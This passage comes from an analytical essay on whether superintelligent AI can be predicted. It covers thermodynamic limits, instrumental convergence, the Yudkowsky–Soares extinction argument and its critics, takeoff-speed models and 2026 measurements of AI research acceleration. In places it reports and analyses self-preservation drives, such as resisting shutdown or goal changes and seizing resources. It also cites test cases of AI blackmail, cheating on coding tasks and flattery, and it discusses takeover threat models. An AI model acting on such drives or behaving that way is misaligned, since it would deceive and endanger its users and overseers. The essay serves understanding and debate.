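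One reader of the essay replied that this is not strange. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room for months, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Another reader pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although gravity is not intelligent. The pinball is a different case, because someone who knew the chance of each bounce could work out where the ball would end up without thinking about any goal. The thermostat is a fair comparison, and it shows that someone can predict an outcome from a goal without understanding a mind, as long as they are confident that something will keep correcting its course until it reaches the goal.

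The method fails if the forecaster is wrong about the goal, and the agent's greater competence then makes the failure more certain. A friend who secretly wants the passenger to miss the flight is more likely to succeed the better he knows the city. Arbital suggests that people can sometimes infer a goal from what an agent's past actions have brought about, but the same actions can fit more than one goal. A friend who has driven to the airport ten times may want to help, or may just like the café there, and his trips might not show which unless something changed, such as the café closing.

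Predicting an outcome from a mind's goals also requires that the mind be competent enough to overcome any opposition. If two equally strong chess programs are both trying to win, knowing their goals does not help predict which one will. Predictions about chess also depend on play being confined to the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do in the game, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence acting in the world would be limited only by the laws of nature.

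### What the laws of nature rule out

One of the limits that physics sets on Ramez Naam's star-powered computer takes only a line of arithmetic to work out. A bit of computer memory is either 0 or 1. To erase it, a machine sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room's temperature, the cost of erasing one bit is at least

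(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If a machine spent all of it on erasing bits, the most it could erase each second would be

(3.8 × 10²⁶) / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷.

Matching this would take more than 10²⁹ computers, each performing 10¹⁸ operations a second and erasing one bit per operation.

The figure depends on the design. At 30 kelvin, each erasure takes a tenth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, so the Sun could power ten times as many. But a colder surface also radiates much less heat. At 300 kelvin, a shell that radiates the Sun's whole output needs a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and light takes 14 minutes to reach it from the centre. At 30 kelvin, the radius has to be a hundred times larger, and light takes about a day. The colder machine could do more computing, but its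 distant parts would take much longer to communicate. Because the limit applies only to erasures, the machine could also avoid much of the energy use through reversible computing, whose steps can be undone and so don't have to erase the information they use.

A limit like this can let us predict that one method will fail, but not that every method will. A common type of encryption uses one of 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If trying each key meant erasing just one bit, our solar-powered machine would need about two trillion times the age of the universe to try them all. But a quantum computer could find the key in roughly 3 × 10³⁸ steps, a mathematician might find a flaw in the encryption, or a thief could steal the key.

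Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable. In 1998 he accepted that the physicist Michael Nielsen had found good counterexamples. One of Nielsen's examples of a limit was the 1982 discovery that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists had known the principles behind the proof since the 1920s, so people may be able to learn more about the limits of a superintelligence without discovering any new physics.

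Chaos also limits what any mind can foresee. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in measurement grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times better than ours would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that intelligence brings diminishing returns in such systems, although a superintelligence might still be better than people at predicting the systems' statistics. However, a superintelligence might not need a forecast to get what it wanted, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting tomorrow's weather.

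### What competition would favour

Naam and Hanson both expect economics and the theory of evolution to apply to future minds. This reasoning depends on very little psychology. If two kinds of program start in a market in equal numbers, and one kind doubles every year while the other grows by half, then after 20 years there will be (2/1.5)²⁰, or about 315, of the faster-growing kind for each of the slower. Someone could predict which kind would be common from the growth rates alone, without understanding either program's thoughts.

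This forecast applies only where many minds compete, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates. Bostrom agreed in 1998 that economic rationality would make some of the behaviour of competing agents predictable, but he suspected that there might not be several independent agents. A single superintelligence with no rivals would not face this selection. Even if there were many, a forecaster would have to know which traits helped a program to multiply, and these might include honesty with customers or skill at deceiving them.

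Economics also offers a prediction about trade with much more capable minds. During the 1998 debate, Anders Sandberg pointed out that an advanced group can gain by trading with a less advanced one if each specialises. Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the machine gives the person three designs for each repair, both gain.

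People might still not be well off. If somebody can build more machines cheaply, the price of a repair will fall to what it costs a machine to do one, and a person may not be able to earn a living at that price. The calculation also assumes that neither side can simply take what it wants.

Hanson also used economics to question Vinge's expectation of very rapid progress. If faster calculation made everything 50 per cent more productive, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would jump to one and a half times its size, then go back to growing by 3 per cent. Vinding likewise thinks that what economists know about growth makes a sudden takeoff by a single AI unlikely. Hanson's argument holds for a single improvement, but it does not rule out faster growth if machines use each improvement to make the next one sooner. He also saw some reason to think that growth rates rise with the size of the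 world economy.

### Means that suit almost any end

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and, later, Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including their own survival, more resources and greater abilities, and to resist changes to their goals. This is called instrumental convergence. For example, a machine built to cure malaria and a machine built to calculate digits of pi would both achieve less if somebody switched them off, and both could use more electricity and better software. The malaria machine would also have reason to resist having its goal changed to calculating pi, because it would then stop working on a cure.

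Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine that people might find one day. Without knowing what the machine was for, they could guess that its metal pipes were made of hard material to keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carried power efficiently. People can therefore sometimes be surer of a mind's methods than of its goals. Deep Blue was the opposite case, because its programmers knew its goal but could not predict its moves.

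Some goals are exceptions. A machine whose only goal is to be switched off by Friday has no reason to keep running after that, and one that has to print a single page has little use for more electricity. More importantly, a useful resource may not be worth what the agent would lose by taking it. If the malaria machine relied on hospitals to distribute its drugs, it could lose more by seizing their electricity than it gained. The argument is a good reason to expect a capable agent to take resources that it can get easily and safely. But we can't predict from it what the agent will do with them, or whether it will find it easier to bargain, steal or wait.

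### Bostrom's forecasts of 1998

Bostrom made two more specific forecasts in the 1998 debate. He thought people could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would colonise space, and that its colonies would spread outwards in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that the makers of the first superintelligence would influence its values, and that it would have the technology to make the world conform to those values. If so, someone who knew the makers' values could predict a good deal about the future.

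The forecast of colonisation applies instrumental convergence, because matter and energy are useful for most large projects. It is precise enough to calculate with. Colonies spreading at half the speed of light would reach every star within 50 light years in a century, which is very roughly 2,000 stars. After two centuries the total would be about eight times as large, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. The forecast does not cover what the colonists would build.

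Some evidence also bears on the prediction that superintelligences would expand. At that speed, colonies could cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, a tiny fraction of its age. If another civilisation in our galaxy had started to expand even a million years ago, it should have reached us by now, but we have seen no sign of one. Perhaps no other civilisation has got that far, or perhaps some superintelligences stay at home. Vinge suggested that advanced civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with, but Bostrom disagreed because he expected them to expand wherever they could.

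Under Bostrom's "track hypothesis", each value that a superintelligence's makers might plausibly have defines a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events are on the track toward that state, they lead inexorably to it. His example was a superintelligence that sees its sole purpose as turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible in such a mind, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

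Bostrom acknowledged that even people who knew which value would prevail might find it hard to work out what arrangement of matter would maximise it. Nobody knows, for example, what a universe with the greatest possible amount of pleasure would look like. He also allowed that the makers of a superintelligence might give it the wrong values by accident, though he described this as a serious mistake and not the normal result.

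That assumption now looks like the weakest part of the forecast. Even if the makers succeed, the forecast still depends on who they will be and whose wishes they will follow. A company's founders, customers and government may want different things. Two people who both value happiness may also disagree about whether a constantly blissful mind with no friends or projects is happy.

### Fleas, dodos and what matters

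Some physical limits may turn out to be wrong, and Vinge wrote in 1998 that some barriers people regard as immutable "may simply be misconceptions". In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years, because no source of energy he knew of could have lasted longer. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about at the time.

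Thomson was right that energy is conserved, but he went wrong by assuming he knew all its sources. Forecasts about superintelligence can rest on either kind of premise. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit follows from the laws of thermodynamics, which have held through a century and a half of new physics. The claim that a civilisation can use only its star's energy depends on a list of sources that could be incomplete.

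A bigger problem is that people can learn little of what they want to know from a limit, even if it is true. If a farmer in 1750 had known that nothing travels faster than light, he still could not have predicted railways, or whether his grandchildren would work in a mill. People who ask about a world with superintelligence usually want to know whether they will be safe, free and able to earn a living, and the limit on erasures doesn't help answer those questions.

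In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney remarked that ants can predict some human behaviour. He conceded that insects probably do not understand anything, but he thought the simple model of the world built into them works reasonably well on humans, compared with how it works on everything else. Butterflies treat people as large animals to avoid, which is correct, since people sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans for a very long time.

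The remark refutes the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one. But Finney judges insects only by the questions their own model can represent. An ant may avoid every human foot and still lose its nest to a digger clearing ground for a car park. That loss matters to the ant, even though the ant could not have used its model to predict it.

Finney's examples are also all survivors. The dodo's model of the world was good enough for Mauritius when no predator hunted adult birds there. Sailors began to arrive regularly at the end of the sixteenth century. Dodos showed little fear of them and died out within about a hundred years, largely because of the animals people brought. Dodos could represent a threat, but they failed to recognise this one. The fleas that live on people today are adapted to human behaviour because, over many generations, fleas that behaved differently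 died, not because fleas foresaw what humans would do.

Unlike insects, people can calculate limits, reason about another mind's goals, notice that their predictions are failing, and ask questions about diggers and car parks. Whether the answers cover what matters to people depends mostly on whether they know the superintelligence's goals.

### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the most prominent recent attempt to predict an outcome without predicting the steps leading to it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they write that they could not predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. They add that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will achieve whatever it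 is aiming for.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hard calls from easy calls in a passage of their book that appears in Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it goes into hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a hard call how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but an easy call that it could, and that humans would go extinct if people built one. They admit that easy calls can fail. In 1972, for example, the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived when her aircraft broke up at about 10,000 metres.

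These forecasts do not all have the same support. Predicting that Stockfish will win depends on knowing its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the preferences of a mature AI would be "practically impossible to predict", so they cannot predict extinction in the same way. Their argument is closer to predicting that an ice cube will melt. They think nearly all the goals that training might produce would lead a superintelligence to use the Earth's resources in ways that killed people as a side effect. Physicists can show that melted arrangements of the ice cube's molecules vastly outnumber frozen ones. The appeal to instrumental convergence is reasonable, but nobody has a comparable way to count the goals a machine might have, or to say how likely training is to produce each one.

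Quirk accepts that AI will eventually far exceed people and could defeat them, but he is less certain that it would choose to. He also objects that the comparison with physics suggests confidence close to that of a natural law. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes the book for not convincingly explaining why humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might serve human aims better. People have spared monkeys partly because some people value them, but they have also cleared a great deal of forest where monkeys used to live. Someone who knew only that humans like resources would have predicted the clearing but not the nature reserves.

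Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the fullest reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome. They dispute the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody watching human ancestors could have predicted ice cream, although evolution had shaped their appetites, and that a trained AI's preferences will be just as surprising. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts all of a network's billions of numerical weights, so it should affect the network's preferences much more directly. They compare training to upbringing, since a person raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn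 it too.

This is a good reason not to treat a machine's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay as intended when the machine has options its trainers never considered. Medieval Christians, for example, grew up in a culture that condemned interest. As trade expanded, merchants and theologians worked out contracts that paid investors a return without counting as loans at interest. It would have been easy to predict what they would say about moneylending, but much harder to predict what they would do once a great deal of money was at stake.

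Barnett and colleagues also argue that the book's theory is untestable, because Yudkowsky and Soares interpret almost anything an AI does as compatible with it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI systems blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the cases fit human drives better. When an AI is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which they say is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

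The charge has some force, since a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour gains little support from either. But the colleague with the cookies is a poor comparison. People trust colleagues because they have long experience of other humans, who mostly do not poison each other even when they could get away with it. Nobody has seen how a machine behaves when it is powerful enough to ignore everyone's wishes. One reader of the reply added that a superintelligence could be dangerous even without alien preferences, because a human with ordinary selfish desires and the same abilities might also cause a disaster. If so, showing that AI drives are human would do little to show that AI is safe.

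## Whether the transition would be a discontinuity

Vinge compared the creation of superhuman minds to the rise of human life on Earth. This is a claim about history, so people could check it afterwards even if they never understood the minds involved. Whether the transition would be a discontinuity depends on what counts as one: a jump in a measured trend, a new cause of change, or the failure of the models people use to forecast the future.

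### Progress measured in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 10 per cent a year and then triples overnight. At the old rate, tripling would have taken

ln 3 / ln 1.1 ≈ 1.0986 / 0.0953 ≈ 11.5 years,

so the quantity is now about 11.5 years ahead of schedule. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate, and anything above that large.

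Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. If a quantity stood at 100 and had been rising in a straight line by 10 units a year, a sudden tripling would add 200 units, or 20 years of progress. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven moderate jumps between 1637 and 1876 when measured against a straight line or an exponential, but none when measured against a hyperbola, a curve on which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

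AI Impacts investigated abrupt jumps in technological progress, starting from about ninety suggestions and ending up with 38 trends, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump worth ten years or more of progress, but only ten events clearly produced a jump of more than a century. Such jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to be abrupt. Nuclear weapons produced a jump worth about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, though it is unclear whether they made explosions any cheaper. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years in the American death rate from syphilis.

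An invention can also make a trend steeper without causing much of a jump. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon afterwards.

Chess ratings are the most relevant case. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by as much as ten years' progress, even though machines overtook the world champion during that period. Machine ability can pass the human level while improving steadily, so the arrival of superintelligence could be an enormous event for people without appearing as a jump on a graph of machine ability.

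### Thinking in place of trial and error

Vinge argued that machine thought would drive change faster than human thought does, just as human thought drove it faster than natural selection. Natural selection needs at least a generation to test a new trait, which for apes is about 25 years, or 13 million minutes. A person deciding how to cross a river can imagine three routes in a minute and reject two of them without trying them.

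This is a good argument that the source of change would be new, but it says less about the pace. Some tests have to happen in the world. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly somebody can think about the results. Suppose thinking takes up 90 per cent of a research project and experiments take up the other 10. If machines make the thinking a thousand times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

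1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000) ≈ 9.9.

Even infinitely fast thought would only bring the factor to 10. Better thinkers might need fewer experiments, or replace some of them with simulations, which is what Vinge had in mind. But a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge it is built on, and people do experiments mostly where that knowledge is missing.

Hanson looked for changes of this kind in economic history. In a 2000 paper and later essays, he described the past as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the human economy grew at a roughly constant rate. He used population as a stand-in for output in the earliest mode. The doubling times are his, in round numbers.

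| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

If machine intelligence started another growth mode and the speed-up were again between 60 and 280 times, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. An economy that doubled every month would double 12 times in a year, which would take 180 years at the present rate. Somebody who had studied only farming would have had no reason to expect industry, and Hanson's pattern suggests that today's economists could be in a similar position.

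Two earlier transitions are weak evidence for predicting a third, though, and the data are poor. Estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from about one million to ten million. Some economists fit the same history with a single hyperbola, using a model in which a larger population has more ideas and so grows faster. In that model, as with the warships, growth accelerates continuously, without separate modes. Both accounts allow for much faster growth in future, but it would be a new mode only in Hanson's.

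### The dispute over human evolution

Bostrom and Vinge used the rise of humankind as a comparison, but Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* used it as evidence of how much more a mind can do after a given improvement in its design. Within a few million years, and apparently without selection becoming stronger, natural selection tripled the size of an ape's brain and made some changes to its layout, and the resulting species went to the Moon. Yudkowsky concluded that modest improvements to a mind can bring very large gains in ability, so an AI might pass quickly from a useful tool to something far beyond human control.

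Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced. Designing technology had little to do with either, so it is unsurprising that a few simple changes to an ape made it vastly better at technology. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage, so if a simple change would make their systems much more useful, they are likely to find it early.

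For example, if a breeder selects dogs for thick coats for a thousand years, one small change in temperament might suddenly produce a superb herder. A breeder who had selected for herding throughout would have found that change much earlier, and the dogs' herding would have improved in small steps.

Christiano expected fast progress even in a "slow takeoff", which he defined as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, which is closer to the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. Yudkowsky doubted that faster growth would come early enough to serve as a warning, because he expected regulation and habit to keep AI out of much of the economy until it was too powerful for those barriers to matter.

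Whether the transition would be discontinuous depends mainly on how closely developers' training targets match the abilities that matter. Developers first train a language model to predict text. Nobody selects for mathematics at that stage, so surprises like the one in human evolution are possible. Later they train it directly on mathematics and programming, which is closer to what Christiano describes. The precedent Yudkowsky cites is also weaker if much of the human gain came from cumulative culture rather than better brains. Language models already get that culture from their training data, so they cannot repeat that part of the gain.

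### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machines' intelligence could keep growing at an accelerating rate, even if they improve themselves. In his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argued that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at its usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expected bottlenecks and physical limits to slow growth. He noted that computing power grew exponentially for decades, while performance in fields such as chess and weather forecasting rose roughly linearly.

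Economic models show what would have to be true for growth to accelerate anyway. Let *A* be the quality of the machines' software, and suppose that each further 1 per cent of improvement takes an amount of work proportional to *A*^β. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If the number of researchers stays the same, progress slows down. But if machines do the research, and software that is *A* times better does *A* times as much of it, then the growth rate is proportional to

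*A* / *A*^β = *A*^(1−β).

Progress accelerates if β is below 1 and slows if it is above 1. Once *A* has quadrupled, a β of 0.5 means that each step takes twice as much work, but four times as much work gets done, so progress is twice as fast. If β is 1.5, each step takes eight times as much work, so progress is half as fast. Published estimates for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1.

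Thorstad's point about bottlenecks makes the condition stricter. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and the computing power stays fixed, then four times the labour gives only twice the research. In the example with β at 0.5, that exactly cancels the acceleration. So the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion by itself, but it might if hardware is also scarce.

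The straight lines are less convincing, because growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. On the chess rating scale, every 400 points added to the gap between two players multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. Nobody knows what the right scale for general intelligence would be. Thorstad also argues against sustained acceleration, which a break in history doesn't require. Industrial growth, for example, has already changed the world, even though it will presumably end one day.

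### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested part of this argument on internal data from Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

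*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

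This is a small break in the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate of the new rate is about 1.9 times the old one. After a year at that pace, the models would be 0.9 years ahead of the old trend, and AI Impacts only counts discontinuities of at least ten years. Whatever happened at Anthropic seems to have made the trend steeper, as the printing press did.

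The finding matters more as a sign that what drives progress is changing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, worked out what a doubling implies. Progress in AI comes from better methods and more computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by a factor of between four (2²) and nine (3²).

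Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra puts the figure today at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If she is right, machines already account for most of the effective research labour, even though overall progress has only doubled. This would be a more gradual version of the handover that Vinge described. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data is too little to tell whether it will compound, and her model's results depend heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments.

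A rival explanation involves no handover. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models also doubled once, in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. The likely cause was a new kind of training that taught models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures, but not on the fourth.

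METR's staff have seen evidence on this that the public has not, including the reasons for their 80 per cent estimate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the published graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This version also fits the points quite well. Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress sped up, but much less confident about why.

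Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against Thorstad's view for the near future, but diminishing returns could still set in later, as they did with chips.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement on 22 November. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the best guide to progress is how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The usual measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. If a model typically gives the right next piece of text a probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p*, so a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 per cent.

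overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives these two losses for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast.

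This change is much bigger than Anthropic's. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so OpenAI is about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. That is still less than ten years, and it came from several successive models rather than a single leap.

The old trend may have been unusually slow, however. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the sudden drop in loss is mainly two years of delayed human research arriving at once, after OpenAI had struggled to scale up the earlier stage. Returning to a normal pace after such a delay would also look like a dramatic acceleration.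 Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

Loss also misses much of what models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149.

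The reverse happened in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend and the general capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For the same models, then, one reasonable measure can show a break when another does not.

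Pachocki's curve is evidence about the trend but provides little evidence about its cause. It gives some support to Yudkowsky's side of the argument about evolution. OpenAI trained its models to predict text, and at some point they became able to prove new theorems. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. However, the loss did not predict the gains from reinforcement learning, and developers aimed that training directly at mathematics.

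### Forecasts and outcomes

Vinge described the singularity as a point where old models must be discarded, and past forecasts of AI progress show how far that has already happened. Some of the worst errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13 per cent, and the actual score was 50 per cent.

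In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the AI experts at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

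Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about a very similar question. Both thought the outcome unlikely, but Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. Since the outcome did occur, someone who had trusted their models equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, which is only a weak reason to prefer it.

Forecasters continued to be surprised after that. In late 2025 another panel run by the institute gave a median chance of 60 per cent that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Within about a year, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. These early successes are consistent with the forecast, but few of the panellists can have put much of that probability on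 2026. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

People have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1965, I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive by the end of the century. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that several current forecasts of task length have also been too high. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks an AI can do reliably. On benchmarks it had doubled every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* reports that for recent models it doubled about every three and a half months.

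Naam compared an extrapolation of such trends with real research work inside OpenAI. The extrapolation implied that the best AI in September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's own central estimate was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, since no system could complete 80 per cent of them if more than a fifth were impossible. But real work is also messier than a benchmark, where a program can mark every answer right or wrong.

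Forecasters have been too cautious about problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, and some have been too bold about ordinary work. Existing models have failed in some places, but nobody has had to discard them all. METR's trend in task length needed a steeper slope, and Naam wants forecasters to use workplace data as well as benchmarks. In 1998 Vinge conceded that a singularity in his sense is a place where a simple model gives way to a more complicated one, and these repairs fit that description. In a full break, new models would fail as quickly as people could fit them, and the forecasts of 2026 are not that bad.

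### Sudden changes and gradual ones

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects the change to feel mild. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had already started but that "the singularity happens bit by bit", as people get used to each wonder and start to expect the next. He noted that an exponential curve looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. This is true at every point on the curve, so if ability grows tenfold a year, last year's machines always seem ten times worse and next year's ten times better.

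Altman runs a company that benefits if people stay calm, but he may well be right that the transition will feel gradual. The rise of humankind would have felt gradual too. For most of 300,000 years, people lived much as their grandparents had, and no generation could have noticed that it was part of a huge upheaval in the history of large animals. So the arrival of superintelligence could be as big a break as Vinge said even if people hardly notice it.

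The suddenness of a change is also a poor guide to whether people can understand it. The atomic bomb brought the largest jump in explosive power that AI Impacts found. The American government published a general account of the physics and the project on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and any educated reader could follow most of it. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 brought more than 2,000 years of progress in message speed, and its principle is simple enough to teach to schoolchildren.

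A slow change can leave everyone behind. Suppose that a person now needs 25 years of study, including school, to understand the newest theories in some science, and that machines add to those theories so steadily that the requirement grows by 3 per cent a year. It passes 60 years after

ln(60/25) / ln 1.03 ≈ 0.875 / 0.0296 ≈ 30 years.

By then, someone who started at five would be 65 before they could read the latest work, and the field would have moved on in the meantime. AI Impacts' measure would show no jumps during those three decades, and a forecaster who extended the trend line would have been right every year.

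## What the claim implies for planning before the transition

People will have to decide how to build a superintelligence, and who should control it, before they can see what it does. In the 1998 debate, Bostrom pointed out that a strong version of Vinge's claim would make it useless to take care over these decisions. On that version, people cannot learn anything about the world after superintelligence, so they could not anticipate how their actions would affect it and would have no reason to try to make the transition go well.

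This is a reason to dislike the claim, but not evidence that it is false. A doctor may be right that a disease has no treatment, even if everyone wishes it had one. Bostrom instead rejected the claim because he thought people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do.

His argument also applies only to unpredictability. A patient who knows how two surgeons' earlier patients fared can sensibly choose between them, even if she doesn't understand their methods and can't imagine the operation. People could likewise have good reason to build one incomprehensible mind rather than another, if they could predict how each would treat them.

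### Whether the claim stops inquiry

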